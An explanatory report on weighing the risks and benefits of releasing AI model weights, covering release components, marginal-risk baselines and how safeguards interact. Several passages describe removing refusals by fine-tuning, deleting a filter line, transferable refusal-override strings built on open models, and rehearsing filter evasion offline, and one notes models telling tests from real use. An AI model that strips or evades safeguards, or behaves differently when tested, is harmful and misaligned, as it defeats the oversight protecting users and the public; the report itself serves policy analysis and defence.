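# Deciding Whether to Release Model Weights: Weighing Risks and Benefits Across the Whole System

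## What is decided when a developer releases model weights

An AI model such as the one behind a chatbot consists mostly of numbers called weights, which determine how the model turns an input into an output. The developer sets the weights by training the model on examples. Some developers publish the weights, so anyone can download the model, run it on suitable hardware, alter it and pass it on. Such a model is called open-weight, whether or not its data and code are public too. Other developers keep the weights on servers they control and let people use the model only through a service. These models are called closed. *AI Openness* (2025), a primer for policymakers from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), put open-weight models at about 55% of the models offered commercially in April 2025.

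### From training to download

A hypothetical developer wants a model that can answer pharmacists' questions about medicines. It starts with random weights and feeds in a textbook sentence with the last word missing ("aspirin thins the ..."). The model predicts the wrong word. The training code then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made "blood" more likely, and it repeats this over an enormous amount of text. The result is a file of numbers, the trained weights. To use it, someone also needs the architecture, which is code that defines the model's structure, and inference code, which loads the weights and runs the model.

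The trained model completes sentences but makes a poor assistant, so the developer fine-tunes it, which means training it further on a few thousand sample conversations. In some of these, a user asks how to poison a relative with heart medication and the assistant declines. After fine-tuning, the model mostly declines such requests too. This tendency to refuse is a safeguard, a measure meant to prevent misuse, and it is stored in the weights.

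The developer then puts the model on its own servers and lets pharmacists use it through a website. It adds a filter that checks each question and answer, a log of what people ask, and accounts that it can suspend. The whole system consists of the model, its safeguards, tools, hosting and users, and the defences around it.

Now the developer posts the weights for download. The file includes the model's refusals but not the filter, the log or the accounts, which ran on the developer's servers. A downloader can run the model with no filter, or fine-tune it on conversations in which the assistant answers the poisoning question. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) report in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that users of the image generator Stable Diffusion could remove its safety filter by deleting a single line of inference code. They add that giving a model new dangerous skills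 is harder than removing a filter, because it takes suitable data, computing power and some expertise. The downloader may also be a hospital that fine-tunes the model on its own list of drugs and runs it on a machine inside the building, so that no patient record leaves.

### What a release contains

"Releasing a model" can mean publishing quite different sets of components. The most detailed inventory is *The Model Openness Framework (MOF) Specification* (2024) from LF AI & Data, a branch of the Linux Foundation. It lists 17 components and sorts them into three classes, each including the classes above it in this table.

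| Class | Components it adds | What users can then do |
|---|---|---|
| III, Open Model | Architecture; final weights; technical report; evaluation results; model card; data card; sample outputs (optional) | Run, fine-tune and redistribute the model, and build products on it |
| II, Open Tooling | Training, validation and testing code; inference code; evaluation code; evaluation data; supporting libraries and tools | Understand the training process and check the developer's benchmark claims |
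| I, Open Science | Research paper; datasets; data preprocessing code; intermediate weights; model metadata (optional) | Audit the model from end to end and reproduce a similar one |

A model card is a short document describing a model's intended uses, test results and risks, and a data card does the same for a dataset. In *The Model Openness Framework*, White, Osborne and colleagues (2024) distinguish two properties that people conflate when they call a model open: completeness, meaning how many of the components the developer has published, and openness, meaning whether the licences let people use them freely. They write that developers withhold training data more often than any other component.

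The classes do not rank releases by danger. Weights published under a restrictive licence do not qualify for any class, yet anyone who downloads them can alter them as easily as the weights of a Class I model. The list also has no separate entry for a safety filter or a system prompt (the standing instructions a service gives its model). It works well as a checklist of what a developer could publish, but it was not meant for deciding whether to publish any of it.

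"Open source" is a narrower label than "open weight", and developers often misuse it. In software, the term has since 1998 meant source code under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it for any purpose. People write source code as instructions, whereas training produces weights, so White and colleagues class weights as data, better suited to an open-data licence. Many models promoted as open source also don't grant these permissions. Meta called Llama 2 open source, although its licence barred commercial use by companies with more than 700 million monthly users and forbade anyone to train other large language models on its outputs. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the software definition, called the label misleading. White and colleagues report that about 65% of models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, had no licence.

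In June 2026 the G7 digital ministers proposed four labels to clear this up. "Weights available" means that the licence restricts use. "Open weights" means an open-source licence on the weights and on the code needed to run them. "Open source" adds the training code and either the training data or a detailed description of any part that the developer cannot share, and "open source with open data" requires all of the data. All four count as open-weight models in the wider sense defined at the start. The differences between them matter a good deal to a company that wants to build a product lawfully, but much less to the risks of a release, because licence terms will not deter someone planning a serious crime. Seger and colleagues set licensing aside for that reason.

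### Why the decision is unusual

Most product decisions leave the maker some control after launch. A developer that publishes weights gives up most of it, in three respects.

Once the weights are released, others can modify the model, so the developer is in effect releasing every model that anyone can make from them. Seger and colleagues conclude that a model that behaves safely under restricted access may not do so after release, and they judge that one graduate-level machine learning course provides enough knowledge to fine-tune a model. Testing the unmodified model therefore gives the developer at most part of the information needed to decide whether to release it.

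The developer also cannot see what people do with the model. Downloaders can copy it, host it themselves and redistribute it beyond the developer's "visibility, influence, or intent" (*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, 2026). *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the spread, use and effects of open models as difficult to understand even in outline. Georgetown University's CSET, a research centre on security and technology policy, notes that sites such as Hugging Face partly remedy this by showing who publishes which modified version. Private use remains invisible. A year without reported harm is therefore weaker evidence of safety for a released model than for a monitored service, and the developer will also undercount the good uses.

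A developer cannot recall model weights once they are public, and the OECD considers it unfeasible to remove every copy. The developer can publish a repaired version but cannot make anyone install it, and a user who likes the flaw has every reason to keep the old file. This matters because developers cannot be confident of finding every problem before release. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous capabilities could escape notice until after deployment. If that happens, the developer of a closed model can add a filter or withdraw the service, while the developer of an open model can only warn users and offer a repaired version.

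Each of these properties also has benefits. The freedom to modify a model lets researchers study its internals and lets the hospital adapt it. Because the developer can't see how the model is used, the hospital has more privacy. Permanence lets a scientist rerun an old experiment on the same weights years later, however the developer has changed its products since.

However, a developer that withholds a model's weights can still release them later, while a release is permanent. A hypothetical example shows why keeping that option can be valuable. Suppose a developer thinks a release has a 95% chance of doing 100 units of good and a 5% chance of doing 1,000 units of harm. Releasing today has an expected value of 95 − 50 = 45. Suppose instead that the developer waits six months, which reduces the benefit by 20 units, and learns by then which case it faces. It releases only in the good case,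 so the expected value is 0.95 × 80 = 76. Waiting is better in this example, even though releasing today also has a positive expected value.

The result depends on the developer learning something in the meantime. If six months of testing would reveal nothing, waiting yields 76 − 50 = 26, and the developer should release at once. With these figures, waiting breaks even with immediate release if testing has a 38% chance of catching the bad case. So "we can always release later" is a good argument only if the developer has a plan to find something out.

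A developer that wants to decide later whether to release a model's weights has to keep them secure until then, because a leak would take away the choice. Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers it had approved case by case, and someone leaked them within about a week.

### What a holistic assessment is

Most of the argument about release is about marginal risk and marginal benefit. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what people can already do without it. Marginal benefit is the benefit it adds beyond what existing models and more restricted access already provide. The existing models and tools used for comparison are called the baseline, which includes non-AI tools such as search engines.

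The OECD recommends this comparison in its primer. It also recommends checking whether another arrangement, such as deeper access for selected researchers, would deliver the same benefits without publishing the weights, and whether the developer could reduce the risk without withholding them.

The primer warns against relying on the marginal comparison alone. Suppose each new release raises some risk by 5%, and each developer compares its model only with the one before. Each developer finds a small increase, so every model passes. After ten releases the risk has grown by 63%, though no assessment showed an increase of more than 5%. The OECD calls this the "boiling frog" effect and asks for a "more holistic and adaptive risk framework" to prevent it, but says little about what the framework would contain.

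A holistic assessment could reasonably compare the marginal benefits and risks of a release across the whole system. It would also consider the total risk and other ways to get the benefits or reduce the risks. The assessor would revise it as capabilities and patterns of use change.

That definition refers to the "whole system" because the effects of a release depend on more than the released model. *Beyond Release* (2025) observes that who can use a published component also depends on computing resources and on how easy the component is to operate. A simple user interface can let malicious people with few computer skills use a model, whether it is open or closed. A release can also create risks in products that the developer never touched, and testing the released model by itself would not reveal them. Seger and colleagues recount that researchers used the weights of two open models, Vicuna-7B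 and LLaMA-2, to construct strings of characters that override a model's refusals, and that the same strings worked on the closed models GPT-4, Bard and Claude.

A model's score on tests of dangerous capabilities is only one input to the release decision. A common shortcut is to withhold any model that scores too high, which ignores the benefits of release and what other available models can already do. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy*, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model released in August 2025, came within 1.2 percentage points of the company's leading closed model on questions about hands-on biological know-how and troubleshooting. Judged on capability alone, that result is alarming. But existing open models, including DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2, performed comparably, so attackers could already get much of what the release might offer them. The testers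 still concluded that releasing gpt-oss-120b could add new biological capabilities.

The opposite shortcut is to decide on principle, but a general preference for either open or closed weights will be wrong for some models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that some models might enable acute misuse if their weights were open, even with safeguards, while others might seriously hinder open science or concentrate power if their weights stayed closed. CSET quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who called the benefits of open-source AI platforms "overwhelming" in terms of progress, safety, economic development and cultural diversity. He may well have been right about the models of that time, but a standing rule based on his view would treat a model that could guide someone through making a pathogen the same as one that drafts emails.

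*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes that openness should follow from rigorous risk assessment and "demonstrated safety" instead of ideology or commercial pressure. This is a better basis than either, but taken literally it leaves out the benefits of release. A model that nobody can prove safe might do far more good than harm, and a harmless one might not be worth the effort of releasing. CSET cautions that when evidence is thin, people weighing a release tend to fall back on whichever concern they started with, and that two people who both put safety first can reach opposite conclusions, one because more people could inspect the model and the other because more people could misuse it. Written estimates at least let others see where they disagree.

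### How the question changed, 2019 to 2024

In February 2019, OpenAI had to decide how to release GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how the company, worried about fake news, impersonation and automated abuse, at first published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters (in essence, weights). It released the 355-million-parameter version in May, the 774-million version in August and the full 1.5-billion version in November. This approach, called staged release, widens access in steps and gathers evidence at each one. Four outside institutions studied misuse, bias and the detection of machine-written text, while OpenAI monitored public forums, where it found some discussion of misuse but minimal evidence of anyone carrying it out.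 The paper acknowledges that OpenAI would probably not have detected misuse by a government. Meanwhile, a group of students had published a similar model, partly to show that it was feasible, so holding back the largest version offered less and less protection. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) later described the delay as a way to buy time, and suggested that a neutral board should choose who gets early access in such cases.

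By 2023 the models were much stronger and the debate had split into open and closed camps. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, replaced the two camps with six levels of access, from fully closed through staged, hosted, programmable and downloadable to fully open. In the same year Seger and colleagues argued that open release had so far done substantially more good than harm, but that some highly capable models likely to appear soon would be too risky to open, at least at first. In 2024 the debate turned to marginal risk, the risk that open models add beyond that of closed models and existing technology. Kapoor and colleagues, in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argued for assessing this risk before restricting open models, and the OECD took up that test in 2025. Who should apply the test is still disputed. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model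 (MAIAM)* (2026) objects that the schemes of Solaiman and of Seger and colleagues leave the decision with the developer, and proposes that regulators administer access instead.

### The steps of an assessment

1. List the components to be published or withheld, and work out what each one lets people do.
2. Choose the baseline: the models and tools that people could use without this release.
3. Test what the model can do after a capable adversary has modified it.
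4. Establish which safeguards survive release, and estimate the residual risk, meaning the risk left once those safeguards count.
5. Estimate the marginal benefits, leaving out those that more restricted access could deliver.
6. Weigh the risks against the benefits, looking at the total risk as well as the increment.
7. Decide how far and how fast to widen access, and write down in advance what evidence would change the plan.

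## How opening each component changes the risks and benefits

An assessment starts by listing the components and what each one lets people do. A lot of policy work skips this step and goes straight to the weights. In *Untangling AI Openness* (2026), Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma complain that the most thorough policy document, a 2024 US government report, dealt almost entirely with the risks of releasing weights. Weights deserve the attention because their release can't be reversed. But a developer also has to decide whether to release data, code, prompts, filters and records, and publishing one component can change how much another matters.

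### The model and the system around it

In February 2024, Mozilla and the Columbia Institute of Global Politics brought together more than 40 researchers and practitioners at the Columbia Convening to work out what "open" should mean for AI. The resulting paper, *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François et al., 2024), distinguishes two "stacks", or layered sets of parts. The model stack holds datasets, code and weights. The system stack contains the model stack and adds the infrastructure beneath it, such as chips and storage, and the product on top, such as the user interface, the system prompt and telemetry (automatic records of use). The paper treats documentation, safeguards and licences as attributes that can apply to parts at any level.

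The model stack of the pharmacists' assistant consists of the textbooks and sample conversations, the training code and the weights. The system stack also includes the website, the filter, the log, the accounts and the servers. Anyone who downloads the weights builds a new system around them, with whatever filter and logging they like, or none.

Basdevant and colleagues think safety questions can't be settled at the level of the model, because a model alone lacks the necessary context. A pharmacist checking a prescription and someone planning a murder can ask about the lethal dose of a heart drug in identical words. The weights alone provide no way to tell the two apart, but a service can do so, at least roughly, by checking its customers' pharmacy licences.

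That is a good reason to look beyond the weights, but the framework gives much more attention to benefits than to risks. Its appendix describes what more openness would enable for dozens of components, and nearly every entry is a benefit. It also classes refusal-trained weights as guardrails, along with filters and system prompts, although people who download the weights get the refusal training but not a hosted filter. A second Columbia Convening addressed openness and safety together in *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025).

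Nobel and colleagues split an AI system into eight parts: computing power, data, source code, weights, system prompts, operational controls and records, applications, and the people who do the work. (Their conclusion leaves out system prompts.) They find both benefits and drawbacks to opening these parts in all four areas they consider: safety, innovation, democratic control and national security.

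In a survey of ten leading models, six had public weights, and all six came with public inference code. Only one, Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B, came with public training code and part of its training data. None of the ten had public usage logs or performance records.

Neither team ran experiments on single components, nor did *Beyond Release*, which lists benefits and risks for each part of a system. Most claims about what an attacker would do with a given component are therefore arguments, though an incident or someone else's measurement supports a few of them.

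### Weights

Releasing a model's finished weights gives users privacy, a version that never changes, and no charge per request. It also gives researchers access to the model's internals.

With open weights, a defender can test the model itself. *Beyond Release* notes that a hosted service may have hidden filters between the tester and the model, and that the developer may change the model without notice, so a tester can't be sure what produced an answer. Nobel and colleagues cite a finding by the security firm CrowdStrike that DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight Chinese model, introduced severe security flaws into code when the prompt contained politically sensitive terms such as "Tibet" or "Falun Gong". The bias appeared to be in the weights themselves, which would presumably have been harder to establish through a hosted service alone.

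Open weights give attackers the same freedoms as other users. They can make unlimited attempts without being logged or risking an account, and they can train the model to stop refusing. According to Nobel and colleagues, people routinely strip the safeguards from open-weight models to produce extremist propaganda, non-consensual deepfakes and automated scams. Withholding the weights prevents this kind of unsupervised use, but people can still misuse the hosted service, steal access keys, or extract information about the model through its API (the interface through which other programs send it requests).

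Publishing a model's weights may also expose some of its training data, because models can reproduce passages they were trained on. Basdevant and colleagues point out that a developer can't easily remove one item from the weights without retraining. So withholding a dataset of patients' letters doesn't fully protect the patients if the weights of a model trained on those letters are public.

The base checkpoint is the model after it has learned to predict text but before fine-tuning has taught it to converse and refuse requests. Releasing it gives people a starting point for adapting the model to another language or line of work, and lets researchers compare it with the finished model to see what safety training changed. It also gives attackers a model that hasn't been trained to refuse, so they don't have to undo that training.

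How much risk the base checkpoint adds depends on what else is public. If the finished weights are out and their refusals are easy to remove, starting from the base checkpoint saves an attacker the small job of removing them, but the attacker must then train the model to converse before it makes a good assistant. If developers find a way to make refusals hard to remove, the base checkpoint becomes the most dangerous file in the release, because attackers can start from it and avoid the protection. A developer that invests in tamper resistance (safeguards in the weights that survive deliberate modification) should probably keep its base checkpoint private. This recommendation is based on reasoning and depends on how well refusals survive modification, which only tests can establish.

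Some developers publish weights besides those of the finished model. EleutherAI, a research group, released 154 snapshots from the training of each of its 16 Pythia models so that others could study how training works. Such snapshots seem nearly harmless when the finished model is already public, since the early ones are weaker versions of it. Adapters, which are small files that modify a large model, may pose more risk. Basdevant and colleagues praise them for being easy to share, but this presumably makes misuse easier too, since one skilled person can make an adapter that removes refusals and others can just download it.

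### Data and training code

Releasing training data mainly helps people who want to check the developer's work. They can look for bias, hate speech and material that should never have been included. Nobel and colleagues describe an investigation by David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, who in 2023 reported child sexual abuse material in a widely used dataset for training image generators. Thiel could examine the dataset because it was open. But publishing a dataset also makes any private or illegal material in it easier for everyone to get.

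Withholding training data protects personal information and trade secrets, and makes it harder for copyright holders to sue. The French company Mistral cited competition when it declined to give details of its training data. When a developer says it is keeping data closed for safety, an assessor should check whether that is the real reason.

Even when a dataset is open, outsiders may not be able to learn why its documents were included. Developers often use other models to decide which documents to keep, and Nobel and colleagues note that those models are frequently neither open nor auditable.

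Preference data consists of pairs of answers in which someone has marked one as better. Developers use it to teach a model caution, among other things. Publishing it lets other developers train the same caution into their own models, but in principle it also lets someone train the opposite by swapping the labels.

Training code and recipes (the settings, the mix of data and the order of the training stages) are of no use to ordinary users and little use to ordinary criminals. They help companies, well-funded laboratories and states, which can afford to train large models. The benefit to a state could be substantial, because a recipe may help it build the next model, while weights give it only the current one. Nobel and colleagues worry that openness lets rival countries skip years of research and billions in spending.

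Published code can also be useless. *Beyond Release* notes that outsiders can hardly run code that depends on a company's internal software libraries. Companies also can't keep a recipe secret forever, because the people who know it change jobs.

Fine-tuning is much cheaper than training from scratch, so fine-tuning code, combined with public weights, helps small laboratories, safety researchers trying out new methods, and people who want to remove a model's refusals. But plenty of good fine-tuning software is already free, so withholding one developer's version probably prevents very little.

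### Software around the model

Publishing inference code makes the model easier to build into other products, and outside programmers have used open inference software to make models cheaper to run. Without that code, the weights of an unusual model may go unused until someone writes a replacement, but existing software can often run a model with a familiar design. Withholding inference code alone is therefore a weak way to limit a release, and none of the six open-weight developers in the survey did so.

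Publishing system prompts is informative and carries little risk. In 2025, xAI changed the prompt of its chatbot Grok to say that it should not avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days, Grok was calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI publishes Grok's prompts, so outsiders could read the instruction. The risk is that an attacker learns the wording of the rules and may find a gap in them. Once the weights are public, keeping the prompt secret achieves almost nothing, since anyone who runs the model can write a new one.

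A safety filter may be a set of hand-written rules or a second model that checks each request and answer. Publishing it gives a hospital or a small company a filter it could not have built, and lets researchers look for flaws, but it also lets attackers practise evading it. Nobel and colleagues observe that people who make deepfakes can test them against an open detector and adjust the fakes until the detector no longer flags them. The messaging service Signal publishes most of its code but keeps its spam detection private for a similar reason.

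Agent software lets a model search the web, run code, store information from earlier sessions and call other programs, as well as write text. Two products with identical weights can behave very differently if only one has these tools. Open agent software lets a small team of honest developers assemble a product from free parts and spend its time on what is new. Researchers can also test their own safeguards on the software.

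Nobel and colleagues argue that ready-made chatbots and agent platforms would help attackers deploy any models they had obtained, and that knowing how an application works makes its filters easier to bypass. Withholding agent software only helps if no comparable package is already public. Several such packages are public, so the case for secrecy is stronger for an unusually capable tool than for another chat interface.

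### Records and licences

Usage records include logs of requests and answers, error reports and performance figures. If developers published them, researchers could learn what people do with a model, defenders could learn which attacks are in circulation, and attackers could learn where the system fails. Publishing records from the pharmacists' assistant might also expose patients, because readers could guess their conditions from the questions. Nobel and colleagues mention that developers have another reason to keep records closed, which is that plaintiffs can use a detailed log as evidence of negligence.

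An AI service could publish aggregated, anonymized usage figures, as Mozilla does for Firefox. Once the model's weights are public, though, these figures can't cover private copies, because the developer never receives their logs.

A licence matters mainly to people who obey the law. Basdevant and colleagues cite research that found more than 70% of the licences for popular datasets on two large sharing sites were unspecified. A hospital's lawyers may well refuse to let it use such a dataset. Restrictive terms therefore reduce the benefits of a release more reliably than they reduce serious harm.

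A developer could still require companies that host its open model to keep a filter in place, which might preserve some protection for everyone who uses the model through them. However, *Beyond Release* warns that customised licences are hard to enforce. It also describes Alibaba's more selective approach of putting permissive licences on smaller models in its Qwen2 family and stricter ones on larger models.

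### Why the effects do not add up

Suppose people send the pharmacists' assistant 1,000 harmful requests and its filter stops 95% of them, so 50 reach the model. If the weights are released, the filter still works on the hosted copy, but someone who runs the downloaded weights without it can send all 1,000 requests to the model.

If the model also declines 80% of the harmful requests that reach it, the hosted service answers 10. Removing only the refusals would raise that to 50, an increase of 40. Removing only the filter would raise it to 200, an increase of 190. Assessing the two losses separately and adding them would therefore suggest 230 extra answers. But releasing the weights makes it possible to remove both safeguards, which would produce 1,000 answers, or 990 extra. The combined increase is larger because each safeguard catches most of what the other misses.

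The hosted figure of 10 is probably too low because it is based on the assumption that requests that get past the filter are no more likely than others to get past the model. Clever wording may well get past both, in which case the hosted service could answer as many as 50.

Filters also depend on accounts and logs. If a filter stops 95% of attempts and the attempts are independent, someone who keeps rewording a request has a better than even chance of getting through within 14 tries. If the developer suspends the account after three blocked requests, the chance falls to about 14%, at least until the person opens another account.

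Publishing a filter can make a hosted service easier to misuse. An attacker with a copy can test thousands of wordings on their own computer and send only the one that works, so the account never collects enough blocked requests to be suspended. A developer that keeps its weights closed therefore has a reason to keep its filter closed too. If the weights are public, publishing the filter does much less harm, because attackers can run the model without it anyway, and honest deployers gain a filter. A developer that releases weights should normally release a filter with them, unless that filter also guards a stronger, closed model. These conclusions follow fairly directly from how filters work, not from an experiment.

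The risk of publishing training data also depends on whether the weights are public. If a developer says it removed every document about making nerve agents before training, publishing the data lets outsiders check that claim. It might also let someone work out what was removed by comparing the dataset with Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. This may help an attacker who has the weights decide what to put back through fine-tuning, but it is little use against a closed model that nobody can fine-tune. The filtering code could reveal more than the data, since it contains the criteria for removal. Publishing only a written description of the excluded categories would give auditors part of the benefit with less of this risk.

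The benefits of opening one component also depend on which others are open. Nobel and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that hits a Black woman in a wheelchair as she crosses a street at night. With the training data, investigators could check whether the car's model had learned from similar scenes. With the weights, they could look for a tendency to give some pedestrians less priority, and with the logs, they could see whether the car detected her at all. Any one of these alone would leave much of the accident unexplained. Basdevant and colleagues note that some research benefits, too, appear only when several components are open together. Their example is work on how large a model should be for a given amount of computing power, which drew on datasets, model designs and checks of data quality.

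Releasing one model's weights can weaken the safeguards of other developers' products. For example, the attack strings that researchers built on open Vicuna models also worked on closed ones. An open application also gives users little independence if it relies on a closed model whose owner sets the rules. Nobel and colleagues call such effects cascading openness and cascading closedness. They doubt that anyone can predict all of them, because different companies control different parts and react to one another.

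Ten components that are each either open or closed already give 1,024 combinations, too many to assess. It makes more sense to compare, as wholes, the few configurations that the developer would seriously consider.

### Who can use what the developer publishes

Publishing a component makes it available, but people may still be unable to use it. *Beyond Release* calls the ability to use a component access, and treats it as what determines who benefits and who is harmed. The paper divides access into resourcing (the money and hardware a person needs), usability (skills, interfaces and tools) and utility (whether the component serves the person's purpose, for instance in their own language).

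Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B shows what resourcing means. Its 405 billion weights take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, and a conversation of the maximum length needs another 123. An Nvidia H100, a chip for AI computing, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model needs 12 of them (933 ÷ 80 = 11.7). At early-2025 prices of about $25,000 each, the chips cost about $300,000, not including the server and electricity.

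A small hospital won't buy the hardware to run DeepSeek-R1 just to answer questions about aspirin, and most criminals won't buy it either. But there are cheaper ways to use the model. Storing each weight in one byte cuts the minimum to eight chips. People can also rent hardware by the hour, or use the model through companies that host it, which in early 2025 charged about $5 per million tokens (pieces of words) of input and $16 per million of output. Small models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, called distilled models, could run on a personal computer. Because a release is permanent and costs will probably fall as hardware changes, a developer that relies on high costs to keep a model away from attackers will probably have less protection over time.

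Outside hosts can filter requests, keep logs and suspend accounts, much as the original developer would. Careful hosts may therefore restore some of the protection lost in a release for people who use the weights through them. However, an attacker can choose a careless host or, with enough money, run the model without one.

Ease of use also brings both benefits and risks, because a simple interface helps unskilled criminals as well as pharmacists. *Beyond Release* gives the example of apps that add a simple interface to an image generator for making sexual images of real people without their consent, with minors among both the users and the victims. The underlying models would have been much less dangerous to those victims if every user had needed to write code.

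A model's utility can change the balance of risks and benefits for a whole region. A model that works well in Swahili becomes useful to both clinics and scammers that operate in Swahili, possibly in places where companies spend less on monitoring abuse. A longer maximum output helps people draft reports, but also helps them produce disinformation in bulk.

There seems to be no settled way to measure all this. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) describes a workshop that still listed measuring degrees of openness across the AI stack as future research, and that noted a tension between expanding openness and making access meaningful for everyone. For now, an assessor can at least ask, for every important group, what it would cost them to use the component, what skills they would need, and how soon either is likely to change.

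### One model in four configurations

An example with invented numbers shows how the components of the pharmacists' assistant work together. Of 1,000 harmful requests, the filter stops 95%, and the model declines 80% of those that reach it unless someone has trained the refusals away.

| Configuration | What users and researchers gain | What the developer can still do | Harmful requests answered, out of 1,000 |
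|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered hosted access | Pharmacists can ask questions through a website; researchers can test the answers | Block requests, suspend accounts, repair or withdraw the model | 10 (50 reach the model) |
| Hosted fine-tuning | A hospital can also adapt the model, but has to upload its drug list | All of the above, and check the training examples that customers upload | 10, or 50 if a customer's fine-tuning removes the refusals |
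| Finished weights with a separate filter | The hospital can run the model in its own building; researchers can study the internals | Publish warnings and repaired versions | 10 if the user keeps the filter; 200 without it; 1,000 if the user removes the refusals too |
| Weights with base checkpoint, data and code | Researchers can also audit the data and study the effect of safety training; a rich laboratory can retrain the model | Publish warnings and repaired versions | As for finished weights, but an attacker can start from a base model that never learned to refuse |

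The last column shows what would happen if everybody who wanted to misuse the model took the same route. Most would probably stay with the website because it is easier. Suppose 10% of the 1,000 harmful requests come from people who download the weights, skip the filter and remove the refusals. All 100 of those requests get answers, as do 9 of the 900 sent through the website. That makes 109 answers, compared with 10 before the release. Even if only 1% of the requests move, the total roughly doubles. For a developer whose hosted safeguards are good, the size of the small group that switches matters more than the average user's behaviour.

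Hosted fine-tuning keeps the filter in place, but *Beyond Release* cites research showing that fine-tuning can override the safeguards in closed models, even when the person doing it means no harm. A hospital that uploads only a drug list might end up with a model that refuses fewer harmful requests. The filter would then have to block whatever the model no longer refuses, so the developer should test each customer's version before making it available.

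Publishing the finished weights causes by far the biggest increase in possible misuse. On these assumptions, adding the base checkpoint, data and code increases it much less, because most people who could misuse them could already misuse the weights. Researchers also gain a good deal from the extra components. A developer who has decided to publish the weights therefore needs a more specific reason than a general fear of misuse to withhold the rest. Such reasons include patients' details in the data, excluded material that an attacker could identify and restore, refusals that would hold up if the base checkpoint stayed private, or a recipe that would help a hostile state train its next model.

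Answering a dangerous question also does not in itself cause harm. If any pharmacology textbook gives the same lethal dose, the extra answers may add almost nothing to what a poisoner could already find out.

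## Choosing what to compare the release with

The pharmacists' assistant gives little extra help to a poisoner who owns a textbook, but it would help a lot if the only other source were a closed model that refuses to answer. Two assessors can therefore agree about what a model can do but disagree about the risk of releasing it because they use different baselines.

### Six steps for one threat

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out six steps for estimating marginal risk, one threat at a time. They adapted the steps from computer security, where analysts write down who might attack, how, and with what resources. One of the paper's two worked examples is using AI to search software for vulnerabilities, or flaws an attacker can exploit.

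1. Identify the threat. Individual hackers, small groups or states could use a model to automate the search for vulnerabilities.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. Attackers already had fuzzing tools, which feed a program odd inputs until something breaks, and free hacking kits such as Metasploit. They also need only one vulnerability, while defenders have to worry about all of them.
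3. Describe the defences that exist already. Companies layer their protections so that one flaw doesn't expose everything, run the same search tools on their own software, and pay outsiders who report flaws.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which malicious users had automated the search with an open model. They also doubted that closed models were much safer here, since a developer would struggle to tell a criminal's search from a security engineer's.
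5. Ask how easily defenders could respond. Researchers had already used language models to extend a popular fuzzing tool, and Google was using them to explain what suspicious files do.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The example assumes that defenders will keep better access to the best tools than attackers have, that they will invest in using them, and that stronger models won't tip the balance towards attack.

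The paper judged the marginal risk from this threat to be low. It reached a very different conclusion about its other example, sexual images of real people made without their consent. People could fine-tune open image generators to depict a particular person, many of the models ran on a phone or laptop, and good defences were hard to find. A general claim that open models are safe or dangerous leaves out large differences like this one.

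Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies, each of a different kind of misuse, and found the risk analysis incomplete in six. For example, one study on biological weapons found that an open model could give accurate information about viruses that cause pandemics, but the same information was on the public internet. Two studies from early 2024 did compare language models with the internet alone, and found no significant increase in access to such information. Kapoor and colleagues add that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong, but it can't show by itself whether open models increase the risk.

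The evidence on software vulnerabilities has changed a lot since then. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, report that an open-weight model developed attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser from security fixes that the browser's maker had published but not yet delivered to users. Each attack took about $1,000 of computing. Because this was an experiment and didn't measure real crimes, step 4 is still only partly answered. But an assessor would need to do new work before repeating the 2024 verdict, and the conclusion now depends mostly on the assumption in step 6 about who has the better tools.

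### Which baseline to use

The framework doesn't prescribe a baseline, and Kapoor and colleagues allow hypothetical ones, such as the same model offered only through an API. In practice, an assessor has about six baselines to choose from, and the choice can completely change the answer.

Suppose a developer estimates that moderately skilled criminals using its new model would succeed in 24 of 100 attempts to break into a small company's network. This figure and the others in the table are invented.

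| Baseline | Successes per 100 attempts without the release | Added by the release |
|---|---|---|
| No AI: the criminals' own knowledge and ordinary hacking tools | 6 | 18 |
| Web search as well | 10 | 14 |
| Closed models whose safeguards work | 12 | 12 |
| Existing open models | 18 | 6 |
| Closed models as criminals can actually misuse them | 21 | 3 |
| Models expected within four months | 26 | None, once they arrive |

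The release quadruples the number of break-ins compared with no AI, but increases it by a seventh compared with closed models, which criminals can also misuse. A developer that wants to release the model will be tempted to choose the baseline at the bottom of the table, and its critics will be tempted to choose the one at the top.

Criminals use whatever works best for them, so the baseline should normally be the best option a particular attacker could actually get. Here that is a misused closed model, and the release adds 3 successes. For a criminal who can't get around a closed model's safeguards, the best option is an existing open model, and the release adds 6. The marginal risk of a release therefore varies with the attacker, which is why the framework's first step is to identify the attackers. Benefits should be measured against the same baseline, since a hospital can use the existing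 models too.

Web search is a fair comparison when the danger comes from a piece of information, such as a lethal dose, but a poor one for a model that can carry out a long attack by itself, because a search engine can't do that.

Existing open models are usually the most informative baseline for an ordinary release. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b looked much less alarming when compared with them than it did from its test scores alone. But the comparison goes out of date within months, and it has to use models that attackers could adapt equally well.

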